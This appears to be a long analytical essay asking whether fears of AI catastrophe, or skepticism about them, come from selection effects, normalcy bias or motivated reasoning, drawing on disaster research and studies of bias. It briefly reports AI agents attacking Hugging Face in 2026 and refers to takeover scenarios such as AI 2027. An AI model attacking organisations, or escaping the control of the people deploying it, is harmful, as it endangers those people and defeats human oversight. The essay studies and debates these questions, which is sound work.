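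Cegłowski had compared superintelligence to a genie from folklore. Scott Alexander answered with a parody, *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* (2017), presented as a lost manuscript by the English Catholic essayist. Alexander's Chesterton replies that fairy tales regularly come true, citing the Wright brothers' airplane, which flew higher than any magic carpet. He thinks it reasonable to doubt the brothers because Leonardo da Vinci had failed to fly, since that failure was evidence of how hard flying is. But he thinks it mad to doubt them because Daedalus flies in a myth, which shows only that people wanted to fly.

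Alexander chose fairy tales that suit his parody, and others, such as those about genies, have not come true. A story about something is not evidence for or against its coming to exist, but Alexander needs only the second half of that claim. Cegłowski's own talk contains an example. Alchemists dreamed of turning base metals into gold, and physicists can now do it, although the gold is radioactive. He observes that a modern account of the atom would have sounded mystical to an alchemist.

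Alexander also responds to the charge that people obsessed with AI neglect ordinary suffering. His Chesterton character lists worriers who gave money to fight malaria, including Bill Gates, who gave two billion pounds, and a doctor, clearly Alexander himself, who gave £7,500 and had treated cholera patients in Haiti. Chesterton offers to eat his hat if the critic has done as much, and a footnote adds, at Cegłowski's request, that he does give to charity. This is a fair defense of the worriers' character, but these donations don't affect the probability that AI will kill anyone.

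### How a community gathers people who already agree

The charge about community is the most serious of the four, because it can be true even if everyone involved is honest and reasons well. Suppose 10,000 people hear an argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and it persuades 30 percent of them if it is good and 3 percent if it is bad. Those it persuades take jobs in AI safety, join the same forums and make friends there. The community has 3,000 members if the argument is good and 300 if it is bad, but in both cases nearly all of them accept it, so their agreement is not evidence of its quality. A visitor would also need to know how many people heard the argument and were not persuaded, which nobody records.

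A selection effect is a distortion that comes from who enters a group rather than how its members reason. It shapes the literature on AI risk because people who find the argument for AI risk weak usually work on something else, so those who believe it write most of the detailed literature. Surveys of AI experts can have a similar problem if worried experts are more willing to answer.

People who join a group because they already fear AI may still be right, just as virologists are right that viruses exist, though almost all of them believed it before they entered the field. But the number of members who share the fear is weak evidence for an outsider. Some members' opinions are better evidence than others'. If a woman joined effective altruism to fight malaria and began to worry about AI years later, her change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of someone who joined because of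 AI, unless her new friends and employers talked her into it.

Some effective altruists also attribute fear of AI within their own movement to group pressure. A safety researcher may depend on donors who already think AI is dangerous. She may gain status by taking the danger more seriously than her colleagues do, or adopt the p(doom) of a senior figure she admires. If fifty people defer to one person, their estimates add little evidence to his. Forecasts about superintelligence also go untested for years, so she risks little by being wrong but would feel the effects of a dispute with her friends immediately.

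A researcher who moved to AI alignment from the neuroscience of bias develops this worry in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. People can favor what they already believe when they choose evidence, judge it, remember it, frame the question, and decide which experts to trust. These biases usually push the same way and roughly multiply, so if each gave the preferred side a 10 percent advantage, the five together would give it about 61 percent. The essay also cites a meta-analysis in which people's odds of choosing evidence that fit their views over evidence that didn't were nearly two to one.

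Those figures come from laboratory tasks, often on political questions, with students or paid online volunteers, and none of them measures people who work on AI risk. The essay also doesn't claim that the bias must make people expect doom. Someone may be attached to a group, or to being the kind of person who is "willing to look doom in the face", but may equally be attached to the hope of a bright future.

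There is some evidence that the community tolerates dissent. Brennan describes members who accept the arguments about AI but reject other arguments that usually go with them, and members who work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Christiano's estimates of the risk are far lower than Yudkowsky's, and both men remain prominent. A group that punished all disagreement would not have produced that range of views. Still, someone who put the risk at one in a million would have little reason to join, so the range doesn't show how open the group is to people who think the whole subject is a mistake.

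Money and status also influence other parts of the field. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, a researcher who leaves the safety community for a conventional career in computer science will still face pressures, though different ones.

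### Concern from outsiders and from people who wanted AI

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander denied that worries about AI risk come from Silicon Valley, an idea on which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang had built a metaphor. If the rationalist and effective altruist movements had produced the fear, people outside them should mostly be calm. But I. J. Good wrote about the danger long before either movement existed. Hinton and Bengio, who are also worried, made their reputations by building neural networks and did not need a safety community for friends or income.

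Hinton and Bengio's agreement counts for more than that of another member of the community worried about AI risk, but it is not wholly independent. The community had been publicizing its arguments for years before Hinton spoke out, and both men may have encountered the danger as the community described it. Other eminent researchers, such as LeCun, knew the same technology and were not persuaded. An outsider should count them too, because counting only the famous people who became worried would repeat the community's selection effect on a smaller scale.

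Many people who worry about AI also had strong reasons to hope for it. Someone who believes that a friendly superintelligence could cure her parents' diseases, and perhaps prevent her own death, would want it to be safe to build. If she concludes that it isn't, her conclusion goes against her wishes. Geraci and Cegłowski unintentionally strengthen this reply when they describe people who dream of immortality through AI.

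It has a limit, though, because Cegłowski's point about heroes applies here. A person who thinks that her work and her friends' work will decide whether AI brings paradise or extinction has an extremely important job, and she would lose that importance if AI turned out to be safe by default. Her wish to matter pushes her toward alarm, and we can't tell from outside whether it is stronger than her hope for paradise, which pushes her toward optimism.

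### Whether temperament explains the fear

The simplest form of the charge is that people with a high p(doom) are just anxious or gloomy. Little research, even from 2025 and 2026, tests this directly. Field's survey and the podcast study by Truong and colleagues examined people's opinions, not their temperaments.

Even a clear link between temperament and estimates of AI risk would be hard to interpret. Suppose a survey found that anxious engineers put the risk at 20 percent on average and calm ones at 5 percent. Temperament would seem to be affecting the answers, but the survey wouldn't show whether the anxious engineers were exaggerating a small danger or the calm ones were overlooking a large one.

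Researchers could learn more by asking the same engineers about risks with known frequencies, such as industrial accidents or large epidemics. If the engineers with the highest p(doom) figures regularly overestimated these risks threefold, we would have a specific reason to discount their fear of AI. If they were accurate and the calm engineers' estimates were too low, we would have a reason to discount the calm engineers' views on AI instead.

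## Normalcy bias, and whether people underrate or overrate catastrophe

People who fear AI accuse many skeptics of normalcy bias, which means expecting no catastrophe mainly because none has happened to them yet. Researchers who study floods, fires and earthquakes have good evidence of something like it. But people who expect things to go on as usual are right most of the time, so that expectation alone doesn't show that a skeptic is biased.

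### How people respond to warnings of disaster

*Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) summarizes about three decades of field research on disasters, mostly in the United States. People usually explain the first signs of danger as something ordinary, such as taking a distant explosion for a truck backfiring or an earthquake for heavy traffic. They interpret vague warnings as hopefully as they can. Even an official warning seldom convinces them by itself, so they check with relatives and neighbors, and they usually act only when others confirm the danger or they can see it for themselves.

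Once people are convinced that they are in danger, they rarely panic. Quarantelli thought panicked flight requires several conditions at once: a confined space, an immediate risk to oneself, a belief that escape is still possible, and a feeling of being alone. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes him as saying that in nearly 700 field studies he could find only "a very few marginal instances" of it. A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977. Guests at first lined up calmly at the exits, though some screamed and pushed when smoke and flames came in. Clarke thinks panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner.

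By "panic" he means reckless flight, often at other people's expense. He accepts that people can be terrified and that they sometimes overreact to imaginary threats, as when Americans mistook powdered milk for anthrax in 2001. The rarity of panic in burning buildings is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge distant dangers.

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 shows both delay and good sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 survivors by telephone as part of its investigation. After the first plane hit the north tower, the median time before people there started to leave was 3 minutes on floors up to the 76th and 5 minutes on floors 77 to 91, near the impact. People who first tried to find out what had happened started to leave later.

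People in the south tower had 16 minutes before the second plane struck. At about 9:00 an announcement told them to return to their offices. Another, within a minute of the impact, told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. Over 90 percent of the survivors had started to leave before the plane hit. About three quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor had got below the area it struck. NIST estimates that 630 occupants of the south tower died, compared with about 1,500 in the north tower.

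These times come only from survivors, so they leave out anyone who died because they waited too long. Delay did little harm on the lower floors, where nearly everyone escaped, but the towers were less than half full. NIST estimates that about 14,000 people would have been unable to get out if each tower had held 19,800.

Delay isn't always due to bias, either. Someone who went back to her desk because of the announcement was following bad advice. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station. People took up to 9 minutes to evacuate when they heard only an alarm, but between 1 and 7 minutes when they also had voice messages, directions from staff or visual displays. Much of the delay apparently came from not knowing what the alarm meant.

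### Floods, smoke and the missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applies similar research to human extinction. People who live on flood plains tend to prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they remember. Dams and levees prevent small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood can then do so much damage that the average yearly loss rises. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underrate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

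Yudkowsky also describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time. When three students sat together, someone reported it 38 percent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10 percent of the time. Each person looks to the others to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm. Yudkowsky thinks people may be doing the same thing when they ask why, if a danger is real, nobody is acting on it.

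Nine years later, Yudkowsky applied this to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People leave anyway because the alarm makes it socially safe. He argued that no signal would make it socially safe to react to AGI in the same way, because someone could explain away any sign short of AGI itself. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

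He added that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

Both examples are of technologies that arrived. People who doubted that fusion power stations would come soon have been right for decades. Yudkowsky grants that some forecasts of "fifty years" come true, but he argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. If so, an expert's feeling that AGI is distant is poor evidence that it is, though this doesn't show that AGI is near.

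Commenters on the essay raised other difficulties. One pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood, so they could perhaps agree on an AI milestone and train themselves to respond to it. Another noted that Yudkowsky had treated an AI that seems smart in conversation as practically the same as AGI, and asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted.

Events since then have only partly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, President Trump still called fear of AI a hoax, so even a dramatic sign remained open to dispute. But Yudkowsky also expected most people to be embarrassed to call AGI close until just before it arrived. The heads of several AI companies now openly say it is close, so he was wrong about that unless AGI is about to arrive.

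His work makes it easy to accuse others of bias, but he warns against this in the 2008 chapter. He tells readers to correct an opponent's factual errors before discussing the opponent's psychology, and to "be very careful not to have too much fun accusing others of biases."

### When expecting continuity is reasonable

If 999 of every 1,000 loud bangs in a town come from trucks, a resident who hears one and assumes it was a truck is reasoning well, even when it turns out to be a bomb. She would be biased only if she still thought it was a truck after seeing the smoke.

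Even a correctly estimated small risk may call for action. Suppose one office alarm in a hundred signals a real fire, and ignoring a real fire carries a 5 percent chance of death. Staying at one's desk when the alarm sounds then carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of death and saves perhaps ten minutes. A worker should leave even though she rightly thinks the alarm is probably false. If she stays, she may have estimated the risk correctly but given it too little weight. Likewise, some people accused of normalcy bias about AI accept that there is a real chance of catastrophe but disagree about what to do.

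In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue carefully for expecting continuity. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Their argument rests on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly forty years, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Experiences like this make people cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to find and correct errors.

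Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine needs power as well as intelligence to cause a catastrophe, and that people decide how much power to give it. Companies have a commercial reason not to use systems they can't control. Because nobody can put reliable numbers on the most speculative risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

In a guide to the essay published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In November they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes an AI that quickly automates its own development and may then wipe out humanity. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of AGI than existed then, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed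 soon. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give reasons for expecting the future to resemble the past, rather than assuming that it must, and they name a condition under which it would not.

To answer Narayanan and Kapoor, a critic has to dispute their reasons. The most doubtful is that slow adoption will keep limiting the effects of AI. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to rebuild a factory or satisfy a hospital regulator, so its progress could speed up long before most businesses changed. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that companies sometimes let AI systems act before they can reliably contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that OpenAI then paused some of its training, which is the kind of correction they expect. That incident alone doesn't show whether companies would have time to correct a much worse failure.

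### Whether people are too optimistic

The charge of normalcy bias would be more plausible if people were generally too hopeful about the future. The classic evidence that they are comes from the psychologist Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. They could not all be right, because if some students' chances were better than average, others' had to be worse.

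Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn, who also worked on the studies of ad hominem arguments described earlier, showed in 2011 that people with no bias at all could give answers like these. Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get a disease, and that each somehow knows whether she will. The average risk is 5 percent, so 95 students correctly say that their own risk is below average, and 5 correctly say that it is above. Measured in percentage points, these differences cancel out:

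95 × (−5) + 5 × (+95) = 0

But many studies since Weinstein's have used a short scale, such as one from −3 for "much less likely than average" to +3 for "much more likely." If the 95 healthy students answer −1 and the other 5 answer +3, the average is −0.8, so the group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. A small sample can have the same effect if it misses the few people who will fall ill.

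By the same reasoning, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, because most of them will correctly say that their chances are below average. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus found this pattern in 2004, but they attributed it to people thinking mostly about themselves. Harris and Hahn showed that the usual method can't establish that people are too optimistic, though they didn't prove that people are realistic.

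Comparing forecasts with what later happened avoids this problem. Yudkowsky describes a study in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and 7 days longer than they had predicted for the worst case. People seem too optimistic about their own plans, which might lead an AI developer to underestimate how long safety work will take.

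Weinstein's study is less relevant to whether the public underrates extinction. His students thought misfortune was more likely to happen to other people than to them, but extinction would happen to everyone. People who are too optimistic about their own health may still be too pessimistic about the world.

### Whether people are too pessimistic

Psychologists have also found a negativity bias, in which bad events and news tend to affect people more strongly than equally good ones. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 versions of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different versions to different readers. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. A click shows interest rather than belief, but the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported in 2014 that people also find a statement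 more credible when it mentions a hazard than when it mentions a benefit.

The news can distort people's estimates of risk. In studies that Yudkowsky describes, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, which in fact killed about 16 times as many. They also thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. They overrated some dangers and underrated others, and their errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each kind of death.

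Detailed stories can make a disaster seem more likely too. At a forecasting conference in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second group gave a higher figure, although two events can't be more likely together than either is alone. A vivid account of how AI destroys humanity could mislead readers in the same way, and so could a detailed story about why it won't. Yudkowsky admits he made a related mistake when he gave a 90 percent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2008 he considered this "complete gibberish."

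Skeptics often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich as an example of failed pessimism. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and world food production grew faster than the population.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. In 1990 the losing side would pay the other the change in the combined price, adjusted for inflation. The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

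The result depended heavily on the decade. Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists reran the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60 percent of the time. Metal prices also depend on much besides scarcity. Tin became cheaper partly because an international agreement that had supported its price collapsed in 1985. The bet is therefore weak evidence about whether the world was running out of resources. Ehrlich also predicted famines that didn't happen, which is much better evidence against his forecasts.

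Still, one can't judge pessimists as a group by listing their failures, because one could make a similar list for optimists. For example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, lost more than $500 million in one day in 1998, under market conditions to which its model had given a negligible probability. Either list may be accurate and still mislead readers who don't know what its compiler left out, as with the reports of coin flips discussed earlier.

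### Why the record of warnings is hard to score

Counting how many serious warnings came true can understate how many were correct, because a warning looks false afterwards if people act on it and prevent the disaster. Suppose 30 of 100 warnings are correct, and people heed half of those and prevent the disasters. An onlooker sees 15 disasters and concludes that 85 warnings were false, when only 70 were.

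The claim that people averted a disaster can also excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence that the danger was real and that people's actions prevented it. There is good evidence that the ozone layer was in danger, since scientists had measured severe thinning over Antarctica before governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible. The evidence is more mixed for the "Y2K" fault, which people feared would disable computers at the start of 2000. Engineers fixed many systems, but some countries that spent little on repairs also had few serious failures. Some of the spending may therefore have been unnecessary, though those countries also benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

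The excuse doesn't work well for Ehrlich. New varieties of wheat and rice helped to prevent the famines he predicted, but plant breeders had started that work long before he published his book. India imported 18,000 tons of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out.

Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would survive to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out how this could distort estimates based on the past. Let P be the probability that a certain kind of catastrophe happens in a given period, and let Q be the probability that it kills every observer if it does. Of all the cases in which observers are still alive at the end of the period, the share with the catastrophe in their past is:

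P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If P is 50 percent and Q is 90 percent, this comes to about 9 percent. Survivors who relied only on their own history would see far fewer of these catastrophes than occur. The effect disappears for disasters that never kill everyone. Sometimes there is also an independent record to check, such as the craters on the Moon, which show how often large objects have struck this part of the solar system.

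Philosophers dispute whether the historical record has a survivorship bias that should change estimates of extinction risk. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not. He accepts that nobody could find human extinction in their own past, but denies that this makes the record misleading in the way that a sample of survivors usually is.

The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, since there is no long history of advanced AI from which to estimate the risk. A few years of survival are weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would still have about a 90 percent chance of surviving the first ten years. Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions tend to give lower estimates of extinction than AI experts do, but those records include no cases of human extinction.

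### Which dangers people underrate

Whether people underrate a rare danger seems to depend partly on how they learn about it. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had some people read the odds of several gambles, while others learned about the same gambles by trying them repeatedly. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, and those who learned by trying chose as if they were less likely, partly because many had seldom or never come across one.

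This could explain why people on flood plains, who have seen mostly quiet years, underrate large floods, while newspaper readers, who know of murder from reports, overrate it. People also tend to underrate common killers that make little news, such as diabetes. Ehrlich made a different mistake. He predicted a shortage that would develop over years and underestimated how farmers and scientists would respond. People have less time to respond to a sudden failure, so his mistake is a better reason to doubt forecasts of slow decline than forecasts of a rapid AI takeover.

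Some features of AI catastrophe lead people to underrate the danger, and others lead them to overrate it. Someone who has used chatbots for years without harm may underrate a disaster outside her experience. Someone who knows the danger mainly from films and detailed scenarios may overrate it. Neither pattern shows what is wrong with a particular skeptic's estimate, so an accuser would need more specific evidence of normalcy bias, such as a skeptic who once said that a certain advance would worry him, then dismissed it without giving a good reason when it happened.

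## Motivated skepticism: the charge that doubters do not want it to be true

Motivated skepticism, unlike normalcy bias, requires a preference about how the future turns out. People who make this charge claim that skeptics would lose something if AI risk were real, that they therefore demand more evidence for it than for claims they like, and that they would accept the danger if they applied the same standard to both. Showing that a skeptic has something to lose is often easy, but it doesn't establish the other two claims.

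### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) describes motivated reasoning this way: people who want a claim to be true ask "Can I believe this?", while people who want it to be false ask "Must I believe this?" The first group nearly always finds some supporting evidence, and the second looks for a flaw, which most evidence has. Either standard can be reasonable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts require only that one side is more probably right. But someone who applies the criminal standard to claims he dislikes and the civil standard to claims he likes can believe what he wants and still feel impartial.

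Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for this pattern among politics students at Stony Brook University, with 126 in one experiment and 136 in another. Each student did one task about gun control and another about affirmative action. In the first task, students opened eight of 16 hidden arguments on a computer, each labeled only with the group that had made it. Although the researchers had asked them to be even-handed, the most politically knowledgeable third of students chose groups on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time.

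In the second task, students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. They tended to rate the arguments for their own side as stronger. Those who knew a lot or felt strongly also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on opposing arguments. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, those about opposing arguments were almost all critical. Among the most knowledgeable students who read about affirmative action, opinions became 27 percent more extreme on average, although everyone had read a balanced set of arguments.

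Students who knew little or had weak opinions showed little or no bias. But Seth Herd, who reviews this research in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, reports that later studies did not replicate the finding that expertise makes bias worse, so the student result gives little reason to worry about AI experts in particular. Expertise doesn't usually reduce bias either.

Taber and Lodge admit that their results have a kinder interpretation. Someone who has thought carefully about gun control may reasonably trust her conclusion more than a lobby's leaflet, and one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. The students may have treated the arguments unequally because of what they already believed, regardless of what they wished were true. In 2025, Little proved that researchers who don't know people's prior beliefs can't tell these two explanations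 apart.

### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Dawson and colleagues made some people want a claim to be false without changing their opinions. They had 44 Cornell students fill in a questionnaire that classified nearly everyone as clearly high or clearly low in emotionality. The students then read that scientists suspected people of one type tended to die young. The researchers chose at random which type each student read about.

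Suppose the hypothesis was that every low-emotion person in a certain study had died early. The students saw four cards, labeled "low emotionality", "high emotionality", "early death" and "late death". Each card stood for one person in the study, with the missing fact about that person on the back. The students had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis. The right ones are "low emotionality" and "late death", because only those could reveal a low-emotion person who died late. People usually overlook the "late death" card.

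Of the students who had read that their own type died young, 46 percent chose correctly, compared with 10 percent of the others. Because the researchers assigned the hypothesis at random, the students' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the gap. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as the claim that all women are bad drivers. Among those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 percent chose correctly, compared with 16 percent of everyone else. This result is less clear, since a woman may already have good evidence that the stereotype is false. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* describes a similar test around the 2012 US presidential election. The results were more complicated and depended on people's ideology, which winner the claim predicted, and whether they answered before or after the vote.

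Herd describes two later studies that also try to isolate motives. In *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024), Celniker and Ditto found that people rated a scientific study's methods much lower when its results clashed with their politics and beliefs than when they didn't know the results. Celniker and Ditto measured prior beliefs separately and found that preferences had their own effect. In a 2026 study, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski falsely told people that their personalities matched a national character and put them on, for example, "team France". Even this trivial loyalty slightly biased their judgments. Herd concludes that motives probably cause a good part of the bias that psychologists observe, but he considers the direct evidence limited.

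None of these studies shows that a motivated skeptic is wrong. The students who felt threatened by the hypothesis tested it better than the others. Similarly, an engineer who badly wants AI to be safe may find a real error in an argument for catastrophe that worried readers missed. Her mistake would be not looking as hard for errors in arguments that AI is safe. Dawson and colleagues add that people who dislike a claim usually accept it when the evidence is strong. Evidence about superintelligence is seldom that strong, so wishes can influence judgment more.

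### What skeptics may be protecting

Yampolskiy's earlier survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), has the fullest list of skeptics' supposed motives. He begins with money, arguing that developers' salaries, stock options and careers depend on building AI without much interference. He compares developers to the tobacco companies that assured people cigarettes were safe.

Another motive is pride. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of self-worth, because it is hard to feel capable when a computer could soon replace you. Researchers may also fear for their field's reputation and funding, or dislike any idea that reminds them of the *Terminator* films. The last motive is dread, which Turing suggested in 1950. But dread can also lead people to check for danger instead of denying it, as when they go back to make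 sure they turned off the stove.

People sometimes suspect such motives in themselves. In *Most of my concerns about AI are probably irrelevant* (2026), a software developer who worries about the safety and correctness of AI-written code admits that he may be reaching conclusions that benefit him. He adds that he could be wrong about quite a few of his concerns and still be right about one or two.

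Yampolskiy also sorts skeptics' objections into six groups, and most of the objections are arguments. For example, some skeptics claim that people can always turn off a dangerous AI, and he replies that people can't easily turn off computer viruses, which are far less capable.

The group he calls "biased objections" is more mixed. "Anti-media bias", his name for the dislike of *Terminator* stories, is his explanation for people's skepticism rather than an argument they make. Two other entries are complaints that public warnings could endanger research funding and that safety work slows developers down. Both complaints could be accurate even if AI is very dangerous.

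But the same group includes the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, which is evidence about the risk if it is true. Yampolskiy replies that the objection misrepresents what researchers think, which is a proper answer. He adds that facts don't depend on votes, and that mathematicians could not make 2 + 2 equal 5 by agreeing that it does. But he defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and if a consensus of safety researchers is evidence, the opinion of other AI researchers is too.

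His list of types of skeptic has a similar problem. It includes "non-experts", who have no training in AI safety, and "wrong experts", who know AI but not AI safety. That leaves only safety researchers as qualified judges, and many of them entered the field because they were already worried. He also doubts that an intelligent person could study the best literature and "remain unconvinced", which comes close to what Ballantyne called dogmatic dismissal.

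Yampolskiy does call skeptics smart and ethical, and he acknowledges that he would benefit if his own field flourished. As a remedy, he suggests a jury of scientists from other fields, who would be somewhat removed from both sides' interests.

### Whether salaries explain the doubt

Yampolskiy supports the charge about money by citing the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man has trouble understanding something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. The remark does not hold for everyone at AI companies, since more than 1,100 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the pace of AI development, in July 2026. Heads of AI companies have also warned of danger, though critics suspect them of gaining from these warnings.

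The letter shows that some people who are paid by AI companies are still concerned. It can't show how many, because the signers selected themselves. Suppose that 12,000 employees would be worried if they had no financial interest. If their salaries and shares persuaded half of them that there was no danger, 6,000 would still be worried, easily enough to produce 1,100 signatures. The letter could therefore look the same whether money had a very large effect on employees' opinions or none.

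The employees who didn't sign are just as hard to interpret. Some may think the danger is small, while others may agree with the letter but fear their managers or dislike open letters. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning and giving up unvested shares, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity. Researchers could better test the effect of money by asking the same engineers about AI risk before they receive shares and again after they sell them.

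Salaries also don't explain the doubts of the many skeptics who are academics with no stake in an AI company. Some, such as Emily Bender, are among the industry's harshest critics and have no obvious wish to protect its profits. Academics can have other motives, and Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, a Q&A with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, notes that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. But an accuser who switches the explanation from salary to pride needs new evidence of pride. Without it, the accuser is assuming that every skeptic must have some motive.

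### When moving the goalposts is evasion

Skeptics often name something that AI can't do and then, once AI does it, say that it never required real intelligence. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy connect it to the "AI effect", in which people call a human ability trivial after a computer has matched it. They observe that the definition of AI gets narrower as AI becomes able to do more.

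Sometimes, however, a success shows that the test was poor. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else, so chess was clearly a worse test than he had thought. Hofstadter remained open to other evidence, and in 2023, after seeing what language models could do, he said that progress in AI frightened him.

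Likelihood ratios show how much a bad test matters. Suppose you think a system with general reasoning ability would pass a certain exam 90 percent of the time, and a system without it only 5 percent of the time. If you gave a new system a 10 percent chance of having this ability, a pass should raise that to 67 percent. Then you learn that the exam questions were in its training data, so a system without the ability would pass 60 percent of the time. Your estimate should now be only 14 percent. You had a good reason to lower your opinion of the exam, even though you did so after the system passed it.

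Such a revision is more suspicious if the skeptic would not have made it after a failure. Ambiguous questions make an exam as unreliable when a system fails as when it passes. A skeptic who cited the failures for years and noticed the ambiguity only after a pass has probably held the pass to a stricter standard. He also gives more reason for suspicion if he can't say what result would change his mind now.

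A skeptic can have good reasons for revising a test and still miss a pattern in his predictions. Suppose he proposes five tests, expects AI to take twenty years to pass each, and sees it pass all five within three years. He may have a fair complaint about every test, but he should still conclude that he tends to underestimate how fast AI improves.

Before accusing a skeptic of moving the goalposts, the accuser has to check that the same person set both standards. If one skeptic said in 1990 that the true test was chess and another says today that it is the ability to run a company, neither has moved the goalposts. People who fear AI can also move them, for example by predicting a disaster by a certain date and choosing a later date each time it fails to happen.

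### How small biases could add up

Herd's argument that small biases multiply includes an example of how much the framing of a question matters. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, such as developers giving a misaligned system dangerous power, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. He raised this to 10 percent in 2023. Nate Soares instead listed three things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe and put the risk above 90 percent. Herd found that simply accepting either framing pushed his own estimate strongly toward its author's.

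To estimate the total effect, he multiplies eight factors. Four are for a person's own framing, selection, evaluation and memory, and four are for the influence of people she respects at the same stages. Each factor is the amount by which bias inflates the odds of what she already favors. Since biases don't always push the same way, he then cuts the part of the total above 1 by 30 percent. The last column gives his results, which he rounds down, for a belief that deserves 50 percent confidence:

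| Kind of thinker | Combined factor | After the cut | Confidence instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about every bias | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful to read both sides | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 63.50 | 44.70 | 97% |

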